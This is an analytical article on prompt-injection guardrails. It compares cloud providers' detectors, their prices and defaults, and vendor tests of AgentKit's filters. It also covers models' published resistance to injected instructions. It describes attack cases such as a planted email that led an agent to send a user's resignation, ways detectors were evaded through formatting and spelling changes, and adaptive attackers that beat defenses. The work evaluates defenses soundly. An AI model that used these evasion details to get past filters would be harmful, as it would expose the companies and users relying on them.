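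Schulhoff also claims that guardrails don't deter attackers, because people in live challenges kept trying even when a guardrail slowed them down. Contestants are poor evidence for this. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues describe, participants competed for money, faced no punishment, and didn't know that a defense might be present. An attacker who could lose an account or be traced has more reason to give up.

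He considers guardrails pointless on chatbots with no tools or private data. A user who wants dangerous information can get it from an open model or directly from ChatGPT, so only the model's developer can prevent that harm. He accepts that hate speech from a company's chatbot looks bad, but says the company can't do anything about it. He is mostly right about dangerous information, though his argument also gives model developers a reason to use guardrails themselves, as Anthropic does. He is less convincing about the company's own interests. A car dealer's chatbot can promise a discount without tools, and a customer can't get that promise from ChatGPT. A filter that stopped half of the embarrassing replies would also have some value.

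Schulhoff sells security courses and attack testing to companies, and the post advertises both, so he has a commercial interest. The post also said that CaMeL fails when an agent needs permission both to read and to send email. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterized CaMeL and that the attack he described doesn't work against it. Companies may therefore have a better alternative to guardrails than his post suggests.

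### What guardrails still stop

In their paper, Nasr and colleagues, including Schulhoff, reach the milder conclusion that detectors are useful as one part of a larger defense, because they are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many attacks seem to be unsophisticated. Chen and colleagues labeled 37,095 of their 38,675 injections as explicit and only 398 as stealthy, although their way of finding injections probably favored the obvious ones. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which screen traffic to a website for known attacks. Such firewalls can protect a badly built application for a while, but they don't replace fixing it.

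Guardrails can also make attackers work harder, but the evidence on how much harder is mixed. A rise from 13 attempts to 46 hardly matters to a program, though it could matter more to a person. In the contest's MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it. In the Prompt Guard challenge, however, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the detector was added. The detector can hardly have helped the attackers, so the two groups of submissions probably differed in skill or effort, and a similar difference may have affected the MELON results.

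An attacker's extra attempts help the defender most if someone notices them in the logs. Repeated flags can reveal an attacker when a single flag wouldn't, and Schulhoff himself considers monitoring valuable.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless emails and half of an attacker's emails, and that its errors are independent. If a harmless supplier sends ten emails, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 9,000, compared with about 95% for an attacker who sends ten. Repeated flags on one sender are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag, which is usually a false alarm.

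In practice the errors aren't independent. A supplier whose standard footer triggers the detector will trigger it every time, and an attacker can change addresses or practice offline. The attacker in this example would get an average of three emails past the detector before the third flag, so the company still needs to limit what the assistant can do with emails that get through.

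## The commodity argument, and the safeguards providers already ship

The commodity argument is that standalone guardrail products, sold by companies that supply neither the model nor the cloud platform, will lose their market. One reason is that every detector lets some attacks through, so a company may see little point in buying one from a specialist when its cloud provider offers another for a few dollars a month.

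### The argument in full

The argument has three premises:

1. Model developers and cloud platforms already supply the functions that guardrail products sell.
2. Models increasingly resist attacks without help, so a separate filter catches less.
3. Buyers prefer protection that comes bundled with something they already use.

If all three are true, companies that sell only the detection of attacks in prompts will run out of customers.

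The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. If models learned to resist nearly every attack, few companies would need a filter, even if the cloud platforms had never built one. If models stopped improving, bundled filters could still take the specialists' customers. But the first and third premises support the conclusion only if both are true, because buyers can't choose a bundled function that doesn't exist, and a complete bundle won't hurt the specialists if buyers prefer to have a separate company do the checking.

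The conclusion also applies only to detectors that read prompts, documents and replies. A company that sells control over agents' permissions, for example, could do well even if the argument is right.

### Free, interchangeable or good enough

A commodity feature is one that buyers treat as interchangeable between suppliers and expect to get cheaply or bundled with something else. Spell-checking is an example, since few people know who made the spell-checker in their email program and hardly anyone pays for it separately.

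People who call guardrails a commodity may mean only that they are free, though a free guardrail can still take up the company's time through false alarms and delays. A stronger claim is that they are interchangeable, meaning that a company could switch suppliers without noticing a difference in which attacks get through or which harmless emails the guardrail blocks.

A guardrail is good enough if the buyer wouldn't pay more for a better one, which depends on the buyer. A book recommendation website could tolerate a filter that misses half of all attacks, but a single missed attack could expose a purchasing department's pricing memo.

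The argument depends most on the free guardrails being good enough. A specialist can survive competition from a free product if its own is clearly better and customers can tell, but not for long if customers are satisfied with the free one or its own fails just as often.

### What the providers offer

OpenAI offers a moderation service that scores text for harmful content and the Guardrails library, which developers add to their own applications. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Bedrock Guardrails. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor are similar services. Meta, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba publish detectors that anyone can download and run.

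The companies describe the threats they cover in pages such as AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* and OpenAI's *Guardrails*. The AWS and Google Cloud prices come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. The Azure prices come from *AI Content Safety*, a guide by Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs. An AWS "text unit" and a Microsoft "text record" each hold up to 1,000 characters.

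| Offer | Threats covered | On by default? | Works with other suppliers' models? | List price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Harmful content, but not injection or jailbreaks | No | Yes | Free, within rate limits |
| OpenAI Guardrails library (preview) | Jailbreaks, injected tool calls, personal data, unapproved links, harmful content | No | Yes, through a compatible interface | Free code, but paid model calls |
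| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Jailbreaks, direct injection, extraction of the system prompt, personal data, harmful content | No | Yes | $0.08 per 1,000 units for the attack check alone, $0.15 with harmful content |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Jailbreaks, direct and indirect injection | Only for attacks in the user's prompt | Yes, as a separate service | $0.38 per 1,000 records |
| Google Model Armor | Jailbreaks, injection, personal data, malicious links, harmful content | Only the filter for child abuse material | Yes | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million |
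| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard | Open attempts at jailbreaks and injection, harmful content | No | Yes | Free download |
| IBM's Granite Guardian | Harmful content, jailbreaks | No | Yes | Free download |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | Jailbreaks, harmful content, banned topics | No | Yes | Free download |
| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard | Harmful content, jailbreaks | No | Yes | Free download |

The first premise holds up well if it means only that providers sell these functions. Together, their guardrails cover jailbreaks, injection and leaks of personal data, and no provider restricts them to its own models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* names OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini as examples of outside models that Bedrock Guardrails can protect. A company that uses several models can therefore put one provider's guardrail in front of all of them.

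The coverage is less even than it appears in the table. OpenAI's moderation service is the only hosted one that is free at any volume, but it has no category for injection and doesn't block anything. According to OpenAI, the model still generates its answer normally, and the application has to decide what to do with the scores. If the application streams the answer, the scores arrive only at the end.

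AWS lists three kinds of attack that its filter covers and defines all of them as user prompts, so its "prompt injection" category includes only direct injection. A developer could pass the text of an email through the same filter, but AWS doesn't say how well that would work.

Google documents some of Model Armor's limits. Model Armor checks each prompt and reply separately, with no memory of the conversation. It doesn't decode text in Base64 or similar formats. It checks the text in PDF and Word files but not the images embedded in them.

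Microsoft says its agent guardrails apply only to agents that a customer builds in Microsoft's own Agent Service, not to other agents the customer has registered in the same control panel.

### What happens if nobody changes the settings

Suppose the purchasing department sets up its email assistant on each of the four large platforms and keeps the default guardrail settings. The supplier's email then arrives with hidden instructions to send the pricing memo.

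With default settings, none of the four platforms' guardrails would check the email for an injection before it reached the model. Azure's default policy screens for attacks in user prompts but not in documents, so it would check what the employee typed but not the email. Model Armor would run only its child abuse filter. Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's library would do nothing, because a developer has to configure them first.

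The model's training might still keep it from following the instructions. But providers generally only make the guardrail available, and customers have to set it up themselves.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields have a setting for documents and an addition called Spotlighting, which is off by default. Microsoft says that Spotlighting converts a document to Base64 before the model reads it, which marks the text as less trustworthy than the user's words. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 3,000-character English email grows to 4,000 characters, and a large document may become too long for the model to process. Models also sometimes mention the encoding in their replies, which can confuse users. Spotlighting doesn't yet work with Foundry agents, although agents are especially likely to read emails from strangers.

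Turning on Amazon Bedrock's prompt-attack filter may not be enough to protect an application. With two common methods of calling a model, the application also has to put tags around the user's text so that the filter can tell it from the developer's instructions. AWS says the filter does not screen those calls for prompt attacks without the tags, so even the strictest setting would have no effect on them.

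Bedrock also has two tiers of filter, Classic and Standard. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced Standard, which handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages. Standard also detects attempts to extract the system prompt, which Classic does not. Both tiers cost the same, but customers who don't opt in to Standard get the weaker Classic filter.

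Security companies now audit these settings. Trend Micro's *Configure Prompt Attack Strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes an automated check that rates a Bedrock attack filter set below High as an unacceptable risk. Prowler's *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes nearly the same check. Both companies sell cloud security services, so they benefit when customers worry about their settings. The worry is reasonable, but checking the filter's strength wouldn't reveal missing tags.

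Cloud platforms have one advantage in configuration. Google lets an administrator set a minimum level of protection that every Model Armor configuration in a project has to meet. The minimum protects the company if a developer forgets a filter or sets one too loosely. A specialist's product also needs sensible settings, and someone usually has to install it first.

### The monthly cost of a million requests

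The attack check is cheap for a company that does set up its guardrail. The table below gives the cost of checking one million inputs a month, for 200-character chat messages and for 3,000-character emails. Google counts about four characters as one token, so these are 50 and 750 tokens.

| Attack check | One million chat messages | One million emails |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | $4.80 | $74.80 |
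| Amazon Bedrock, attack check alone | $80 | $240 |
| Amazon Bedrock, all content filters | $150 | $450 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | $380 | $1,140 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rented from AWS | $75 | $124 |
| OpenAI's library, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge | $374 | $528 |

Model Armor processes 750 million tokens for the emails. The first 2 million are free and the other 748 million cost $0.10 per million, which comes to $74.80. Bedrock counts each email as three units, so it charges for 3 million units at $0.08 per thousand, or $240. Azure charges for 3 million records at $0.38 per thousand, or $1,140. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* lists 5,000 free records a month, but only on a separate free plan that stops working when they run out, so they don't reduce this bill.

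The last two rows are rougher estimates. They assume that the judge reads 450 tokens of instructions with each input and writes 200 tokens, including its reasoning. They use AWS's August 2026 US prices, which are $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and $0.22 and $1.32 for Luna. OpenAI releases the library's code under the permissive MIT license but warns developers that the checks call paid services.

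Companies that run a downloaded detector pay only for computing, which would cost about $180 per million web pages for Chen and colleagues' small detector.

The main model costs far more than most of these checks. At AWS's prices, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, would cost $4,950 to read the million emails and write a 250-token reply to each. Model Armor's check would add 1.5% to that, Bedrock's attack check about 5%, and Prompt Shields 23%.

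Agents cost more to protect because they read more. If each request led the agent to read ten emails or files of this length, the choice of supplier would start to matter, because the monthly bill would be about $750 with Model Armor, $2,400 with Bedrock's attack check and $11,400 with Prompt Shields.

A specialist can't easily win customers on price when they already get Google's Model Armor at no extra charge. Google includes it in subscriptions to its Gemini Enterprise app. Paid Security Command Center subscriptions come with 3 billion Model Armor tokens a month, enough for four million of these emails.

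Prices have also fallen. Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, announced a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice the price Turbo360 lists now. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters, to $0.15, so AWS had also been charging $0.75. Competition and cheaper computing are both likely reasons, though cheaper computing would have helped specialists as much as cloud providers.

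So detection is close to free, but the prices suggest that buyers don't treat the services as interchangeable. Azure's check costs nearly five times as much per 1,000 characters as AWS's, and Microsoft would struggle to charge that much if customers compared suppliers and switched easily. Many customers probably use whatever their own cloud offers without comparing it to the alternatives.

### Why detectors are easy to copy

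A company that wants to build a basic detector can download most of what it needs. Researchers have published large collections of jailbreaks and injections. Small encoder models such as DeBERTa and finished detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 are free. Meta and Protect AI built their detectors the usual way, by fine-tuning a small model on labeled examples. Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as a fine-tuned model too.

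Building a basic detector takes little data. Akinrele and Gowda trained one on only 694 prompts, and it caught nearly all attacks from the same sources as its training data, which would look impressive in a sales demonstration.

Suppliers also reuse each other's work. OpenAI's library can use Presidio, an open-source framework that OpenAI didn't write, to find personal data. AWS sells access to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard alongside its own guardrails. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on November 20, 2026, five of them at least partly open source. The list shows that the market is crowded, but the index had not yet published its own test results for any of the products.

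The recipe reliably produces only a detector for attacks like those in its training data. Akinrele and Gowda's detectors did much worse on other kinds of data. A detector that kept working against new attacks would be much harder to copy, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks suggest that specialists don't have one either.

A free detector also needs maintenance, because attackers keep changing their methods. According to the index, the developers of LLM Guard, which Akinrele and Gowda had tested in May, stopped maintaining it in July 2026. Another open-source scanner, Vigil, had received no new code since January 2024. A company that relies on either now has to update the tool itself or replace it.

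### Switching between suppliers

Guardrails are not interchangeable, so the purchasing department could not safely copy its settings if it moved its assistant from AWS to Google Cloud. On Bedrock, setting the attack filter to High gives the strictest filtering. In Model Armor, High is the loosest setting, because the filter acts only when it rates an attack as nearly certain. The strictest setting there is "Low and above".

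Microsoft's documentation confusingly labels the Low setting for harmful content "least restrictive". As described there, the setting flags anything of low severity or above, so it would block the most.

The suppliers also disagree about which setting to use. Trend Micro and Prowler recommend the strictest one on Bedrock, while Google recommends starting Model Armor's injection filter at its medium or loosest setting to avoid false alarms. Google's advice is better for most companies, at least until they have measured false alarms on their own mail.

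Language support also differs between providers. Microsoft trained and tested its harmful content filters on eight languages and says quality may vary in others. A company with staff in Bangkok can't assume that Azure's filters will behave like Bedrock's Standard tier, or that either will work as well in Thai as in English.

Results can change even if a customer stays with one supplier. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and says customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them after an upgrade.

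None of this makes switching very hard. An engineer could probably connect a new service in a day or two, then spend longer testing thresholds. The functions are similar enough to compete, but they differ enough that a replacement needs testing.

### Zenity's tests of AgentKit

The best-known criticism of a provider's guardrails is Zenity Labs' *Breaking down AgentKit's Guardrails*. AgentKit, OpenAI's set of tools for building agents, includes guardrails for personal data, hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), harmful content and jailbreaks. Zenity argues that each one relies on a bad assumption. The company sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if companies decide that OpenAI's protection isn't enough.

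Zenity found that small changes in format or capitalization could hide personal data from the first guardrail. This is a familiar weakness of pattern matching, though one example is doubtful because Zenity describes the missed identity number as shorter than usual. It may not have been valid, and a filter would be right to ignore an invalid number. The more important criticism is that confidential business information, such as the purchasing department's price ceiling, often has no standard format for a filter to match.

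The harmful content filter caught an openly toxic sentence but missed it after minor spelling changes that left it easy for a person to read.

Zenity promises to test all four guardrails but shows results for only these two. For the others, it quotes the instructions that OpenAI gives the judging model and criticizes the design. It objects that the jailbreak guardrail uses one language model to protect another, so a disguised request could fool both. Other researchers have shown that this can happen, but Zenity doesn't demonstrate it on this guardrail.

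Zenity's objection to the hallucination guardrail, that it relies on the assumption that a confident model is correct, is weaker. The instructions Zenity quotes require the judge to compare each claim with documents the developer has supplied. The judge can still make mistakes, but it doesn't rely on its confidence alone.

Zenity's post gives only a handful of examples, with no detection rate or false positive rate. It also predates OpenAI's current models, since the judges it names include GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. The examples are good evidence that AgentKit's simpler filters were easy to get around, but they give little indication of how often the filters fail in normal use.

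An article in SD Times, a trade magazine for software developers, makes the same criticisms, partly in the same words, so it shouldn't count as a second test. It usefully adds that OpenAI's defaults aim at general safety and don't fit the particular risks of a bank, a hospital or a manufacturer. That is true, but a specialist's defaults wouldn't fit all three either, so the specialist has an advantage only if it adapts them.

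Ansari (2026), who has no obvious product to sell, also warns that an available control may not work. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing AI systems while they are in use. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already runs the necessary technology commercially. Ansari stresses that this rating covers only availability, and that resistance to attackers varies substantially. The first premise can therefore be true of every guardrail function in the providers' price lists while buyers remain badly protected.

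Specialists benefit from that gap only if their own detectors are better, and Zenity didn't run its examples through any competing product. Earlier comparisons offer little evidence that specialists' detectors are better. Lakera did not stand out from the providers' services in Tasawong and colleagues' tests, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat Protect AI's detector as often as they beat Model Armor. A buyer who knew this would have little reason to pay another company for a detector that fails just as often, and good reason to limit what the assistant can do.

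## How far the models themselves now resist

The commodity argument's second premise is that a company whose model ignores planted instructions has less need for any detector, whoever sells it. The newest models support this premise much better than those of a year ago. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model in September, found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded only 1.0% of the time on a benchmark of indirect injections. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites figures OpenAI reported in October, which show that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones.

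But in Anthropic's card, one attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts on coding tasks given to Fable 5.1. The results depend heavily on the attacker, the task and which model ends up answering.

### How developers build in resistance

A ranking of roles like the one in OpenAI's message format works only if training teaches the model to follow it. Developers generate conversations in which instructions conflict. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to do something else. Developers reward answers that obey the higher-ranked instruction, which makes such answers more likely. The training also needs examples of harmless instructions in documents, or the model couldn't help an employee who asks it to do what a colleague requested in an email.

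GPT-6 Sol failed 0.01% of the direct tests and 2.87% of the indirect ones, nearly 300 times as often. One likely reason is that a model can refuse a hostile message from a user, but it has to read and use an email or web page that has hostile instructions planted in it.

Adversarial training adds examples from an attacker that keeps improving. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this method for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train an LLM to write injections. This LLM can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The LLM then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that work and releases the new version to users.

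One of these attacks was an email with planted instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real attackers because it can read reasoning that the company doesn't show outsiders. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. But the post gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it is poor evidence of how well the method works.

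By July 2026 OpenAI had trained a new automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models scored so well on the common robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure progress.

Anthropic's checks on tool results, which it calls probes, and the action classifier that auto mode adds are guardrails from the model's developer, so they support the first premise, that providers already supply what specialists sell. To see whether the model resists attacks without them, a buyer has to look at results with these guardrails switched off.

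### Results with the checks off and on

This table shows Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1. In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface. Except in the first row, each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Injection checks off | Injection checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
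| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, none (auto mode) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios (probes) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, older attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios (probes) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios (probes) |

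Anthropic released the next version on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table describes its previous model.

The security firm Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that people submitted to public contests, keeping 1,804 that worked on many models. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came from graphical interfaces, where an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.3% in coding tasks and zero in tasks that used other tools.

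Graphical interfaces were a much bigger problem in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those rates would correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used in later computer-use tests. In a coding test, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts.

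By July, Opus 5 failed in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios, with or without probes, again with 200 attempts in each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports that the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Neither model had added safeguards in that test, so the improvement came from the models.

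The browser results are harder to credit to the model. Attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. With the checks off, they succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5, both using extended reasoning. With auto mode on, they succeeded in one against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. Opus 4.8 with auto mode was therefore safer in this test than Opus 5 on its own.

The Decoder reported the zero result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which goes too far. In the September version of the browser test, testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, without tuning them to auto mode. Anthropic was more careful when it released an earlier browser agent based on Opus 4.5. It found that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of 1.4% with the best safeguards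 and 8.0% without them, and warned that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk".

### Fifteen attempts at 0.2%

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in July's Gray Swan test. If every attempt had the same chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

The reported figure was 2.0%. The gap probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attack has succeeded in an easy scenario, further successes there don't raise the figure, while extra attempts in a hard scenario mostly fail. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

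As an extreme example, suppose attacks never succeed in 27 of the test's 28 scenarios and succeed 5.6% of the time in the other. The average success rate per attempt over all 28 is still 0.2%. Fifteen attempts in the weak scenario have a 1 − 0.944¹⁵ chance of at least one success, or about 58%. Averaged over all 28 scenarios, that is 2.1%, almost exactly what Anthropic reported.

The browser test shows the same clustering. With the checks off, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, roughly 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

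Clustering lowers the average but makes it a worse guide for any one company. In the extreme example, a purchasing department whose assistant resembled the weak scenario would face a 58% risk after 15 hostile emails, while every other company would face none. The department couldn't tell from the average which group it was in.

The number of attempts matters for OpenAI's figure too. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate applied independently to each attempt, an attacker would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The chance would be lower if the failures were clustered.

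### The same model against a stronger attacker

Opus 5's results show how much a low attack success rate can depend on the test. In July, an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on 40 coding scenarios, with the checks off. In September, Gray Swan tried a version of the attacker that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

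Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts may give them away. This is a fair point about a purchasing department's private assistant, but it is weaker for a product like Claude Code, because attackers can subscribe to it and practice on their own accounts.

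Opus 5 looked worse even on a larger set of fixed attacks. Between July and September, Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.8%. The setup also changed, because the September test included Anthropic's blocking classifiers, which sometimes pass a request to an older model.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a sharper reversal. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. This appears to be the case that Willison called a "confused environment attack", in which the model never followed a malicious instruction.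 Training a model to ignore planted instructions can't help much against this kind of attack.

Nasr and colleagues had found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in 2025, and Anthropic cites their study as a warning about its own benchmarks. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Later results fit that view, though the comparison is mildly reassuring because people manage to use email despite scams. OpenAI expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive, and in February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits the damage from injections that succeed.

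### When an older model answers

Customers who choose Fable 5.1 sometimes get responses from an older model, because Anthropic's classifiers can reroute requests they flag as potentially helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Coding work often triggers the cybersecurity classifier. In the test with the older coding attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the responses that customers would expect to come from Fable 5.1.

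Opus 4.8 also accounted for all the successful attacks in both coding tests. With the stronger attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison between the two models may not be fair, since the rerouted requests were the ones that looked most like hacking and probably differed in other ways too.

The safeguard against misuse by customers therefore made those customers easier for strangers to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. For now, a company that relies on a model's published resistance needs to know how often another model will answer in its place. The added risk varies by task. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 23% of runs went to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded at similarly low rates against both models.

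Many companies choose older or cheaper models, which can be far easier to attack. In July's Gray Swan results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against the mid-priced Terra and 43.9% against Luna. In September, the lowest rate for a model from another developer was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Applications that run on these models don't get the resistance of Fable 5.1, whose rate was 1.0%. Neither do companies that run an old open-weight model on their own computers, because that copy stays the same unless they update it.

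These comparisons come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the results. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. The results leave out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than its rivals. This exclusion seems reasonable, but it means the benchmark measures how well attacks transfer from one model to another, and an attacker who works on a particular model could do better.

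Anthropic's reporting is still unusually useful because it separates tasks, attempts and safeguards. In February, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer to publish numbers of this kind. A single percentage, like the one for GPT-6 Sol, is hard to compare with Anthropic's numbers. In September, Anthropic also corrected an error by Gray Swan, which had labeled some earlier runs "without thinking" even though the models had reasoned before answering.

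In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only one it knows of that has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor benefits from finding holes that others miss. If it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the usual tests well, but those tests missed attacks that work.

### Jailbreaks are a separate problem

A model can get better at resisting injections without getting better at resisting jailbreaks. A jailbreak comes from the user, whom the model should normally obey. Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's still protects the developer's rules, but the model also has to judge whether the request is harmful.

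Fable 5.1 was the best of Anthropic's models on the Gray Swan injection benchmark, but it did slightly worse than recent Claude models on ordinary harmful requests. In agent tests, it refused fewer malicious computer-use tasks than Opus 5 (85.71% compared with 93.75%) but more malicious coding requests (90.3% compared with 83.6%). Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards that protect its products. The tests measure willingness to help with harmful work, so they are only a rough guide to how the models would handle a skilled jailbreaker.

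Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which also has separate classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. According to SecurityWeek, the company had earlier disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general public information. This evidence matters for a company with a public chatbot, but the injection results matter more for the purchasing department.

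### What is left for an outside filter to catch

As a model improves, a filter prevents fewer successful attacks but raises just as many false alarms. In the earlier example, a service receives a million requests, including 1,000 attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. If 3.1% of attacks would succeed without the detector, the rate for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the detector would prevent about 29 successful attacks and raise roughly 340 false alarms for each one prevented. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, it would prevent about one successful attack and raise more than 10,000 false alarms per attack prevented.

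Even that overstates how much the detector helps, because an injection that fools a well-trained model probably looks more like ordinary text than most injections do, so the detector would be more likely to miss it too.

This supports the second premise for a company that uses one of the most resistant models and faces mostly crude attacks. The premise doesn't hold against Gray Swan's stronger attacker. In that test, Anthropic's probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, so checking tool results was still well worth doing. Some attacks got past the probes in every scenario, but an outside detector would have to catch the ones that both the model and the probes had missed. Anthropic's results don't show whether any outside detector can do that.

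A filter is more useful in front of a cheap or old model. But the company should compare the filter's cost with that of a better model, which would also stop attacks that the filter misses.

Resistance to injection also doesn't prevent a thief from writing from a client's real account, a car dealer's chatbot from agreeing to too low a price, or an employee from pasting a customer list into a chatbot. Companies still need other controls for risks like these.

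## What buyers choose, and what separate products still offer

The commodity argument's third premise is that a company that needs a filter, perhaps because it runs an older model, will prefer one bundled with something it already uses. Surveys of security staff mostly support this, but the bundle is often a general security platform from a company that makes neither the model nor the cloud service, which changes what the argument can conclude.

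### Care's forecast

In an October 2026 interview, Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, said that standalone products for detecting prompt injection are "on borrowed time" (*Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Zorz, 2026). He predicted that gateways and model providers' own guardrails will absorb them. A gateway is a server that passes a company's traffic to its models, so it can apply the same checks to every model.

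Care bases his argument on the history of fraud detection. Early vendors sold separate tools, such as device recognition and payment rules. In his account, these became a market when buyers realized they had to combine the signals and decide on each payment as it happened. He regards a prompt filter as one such signal. He expects the lasting product to be one that decides what an agent may do as the agent runs, taking into account whom the agent is acting for.

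The comparison is plausible, but banks usually learn which payments were fraudulent because customers complain, so they can correct their systems. A company may never find out that its assistant leaked a pricing memo.

Care also says that consolidation has started, and gives three examples from 2026: Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono, and Check Point "moved on" Cyata. All three startups secure the accounts and credentials that agents and other software use. Their products are closer to the one Care expects to survive than to the filters he expects to disappear, so these deals are weak evidence for this part of his forecast.

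*Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025), written ten months earlier, supports this claim better. It called prompt security "table stakes", meaning that buyers expect it in every product. Most products could detect basic injections and jailbreaks, but they offered little protection against indirect injection or attacks spread over several steps. Providers could therefore build in the standard detector without solving the purchasing department's main problem, which is indirect injection through email from outside.

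Microsoft distributes this report, which ranks Microsoft among the four overall leaders. Another leader is a startup, Enkrypt AI, so Care evidently didn't think a small company's product had to be worse.

### What buyers use and plan to buy

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from a survey by the security executives Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu. More than 300 security professionals told them how their organizations secure AI. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, gives this order, from most to least common:

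1. General security tools and processes the organization already had
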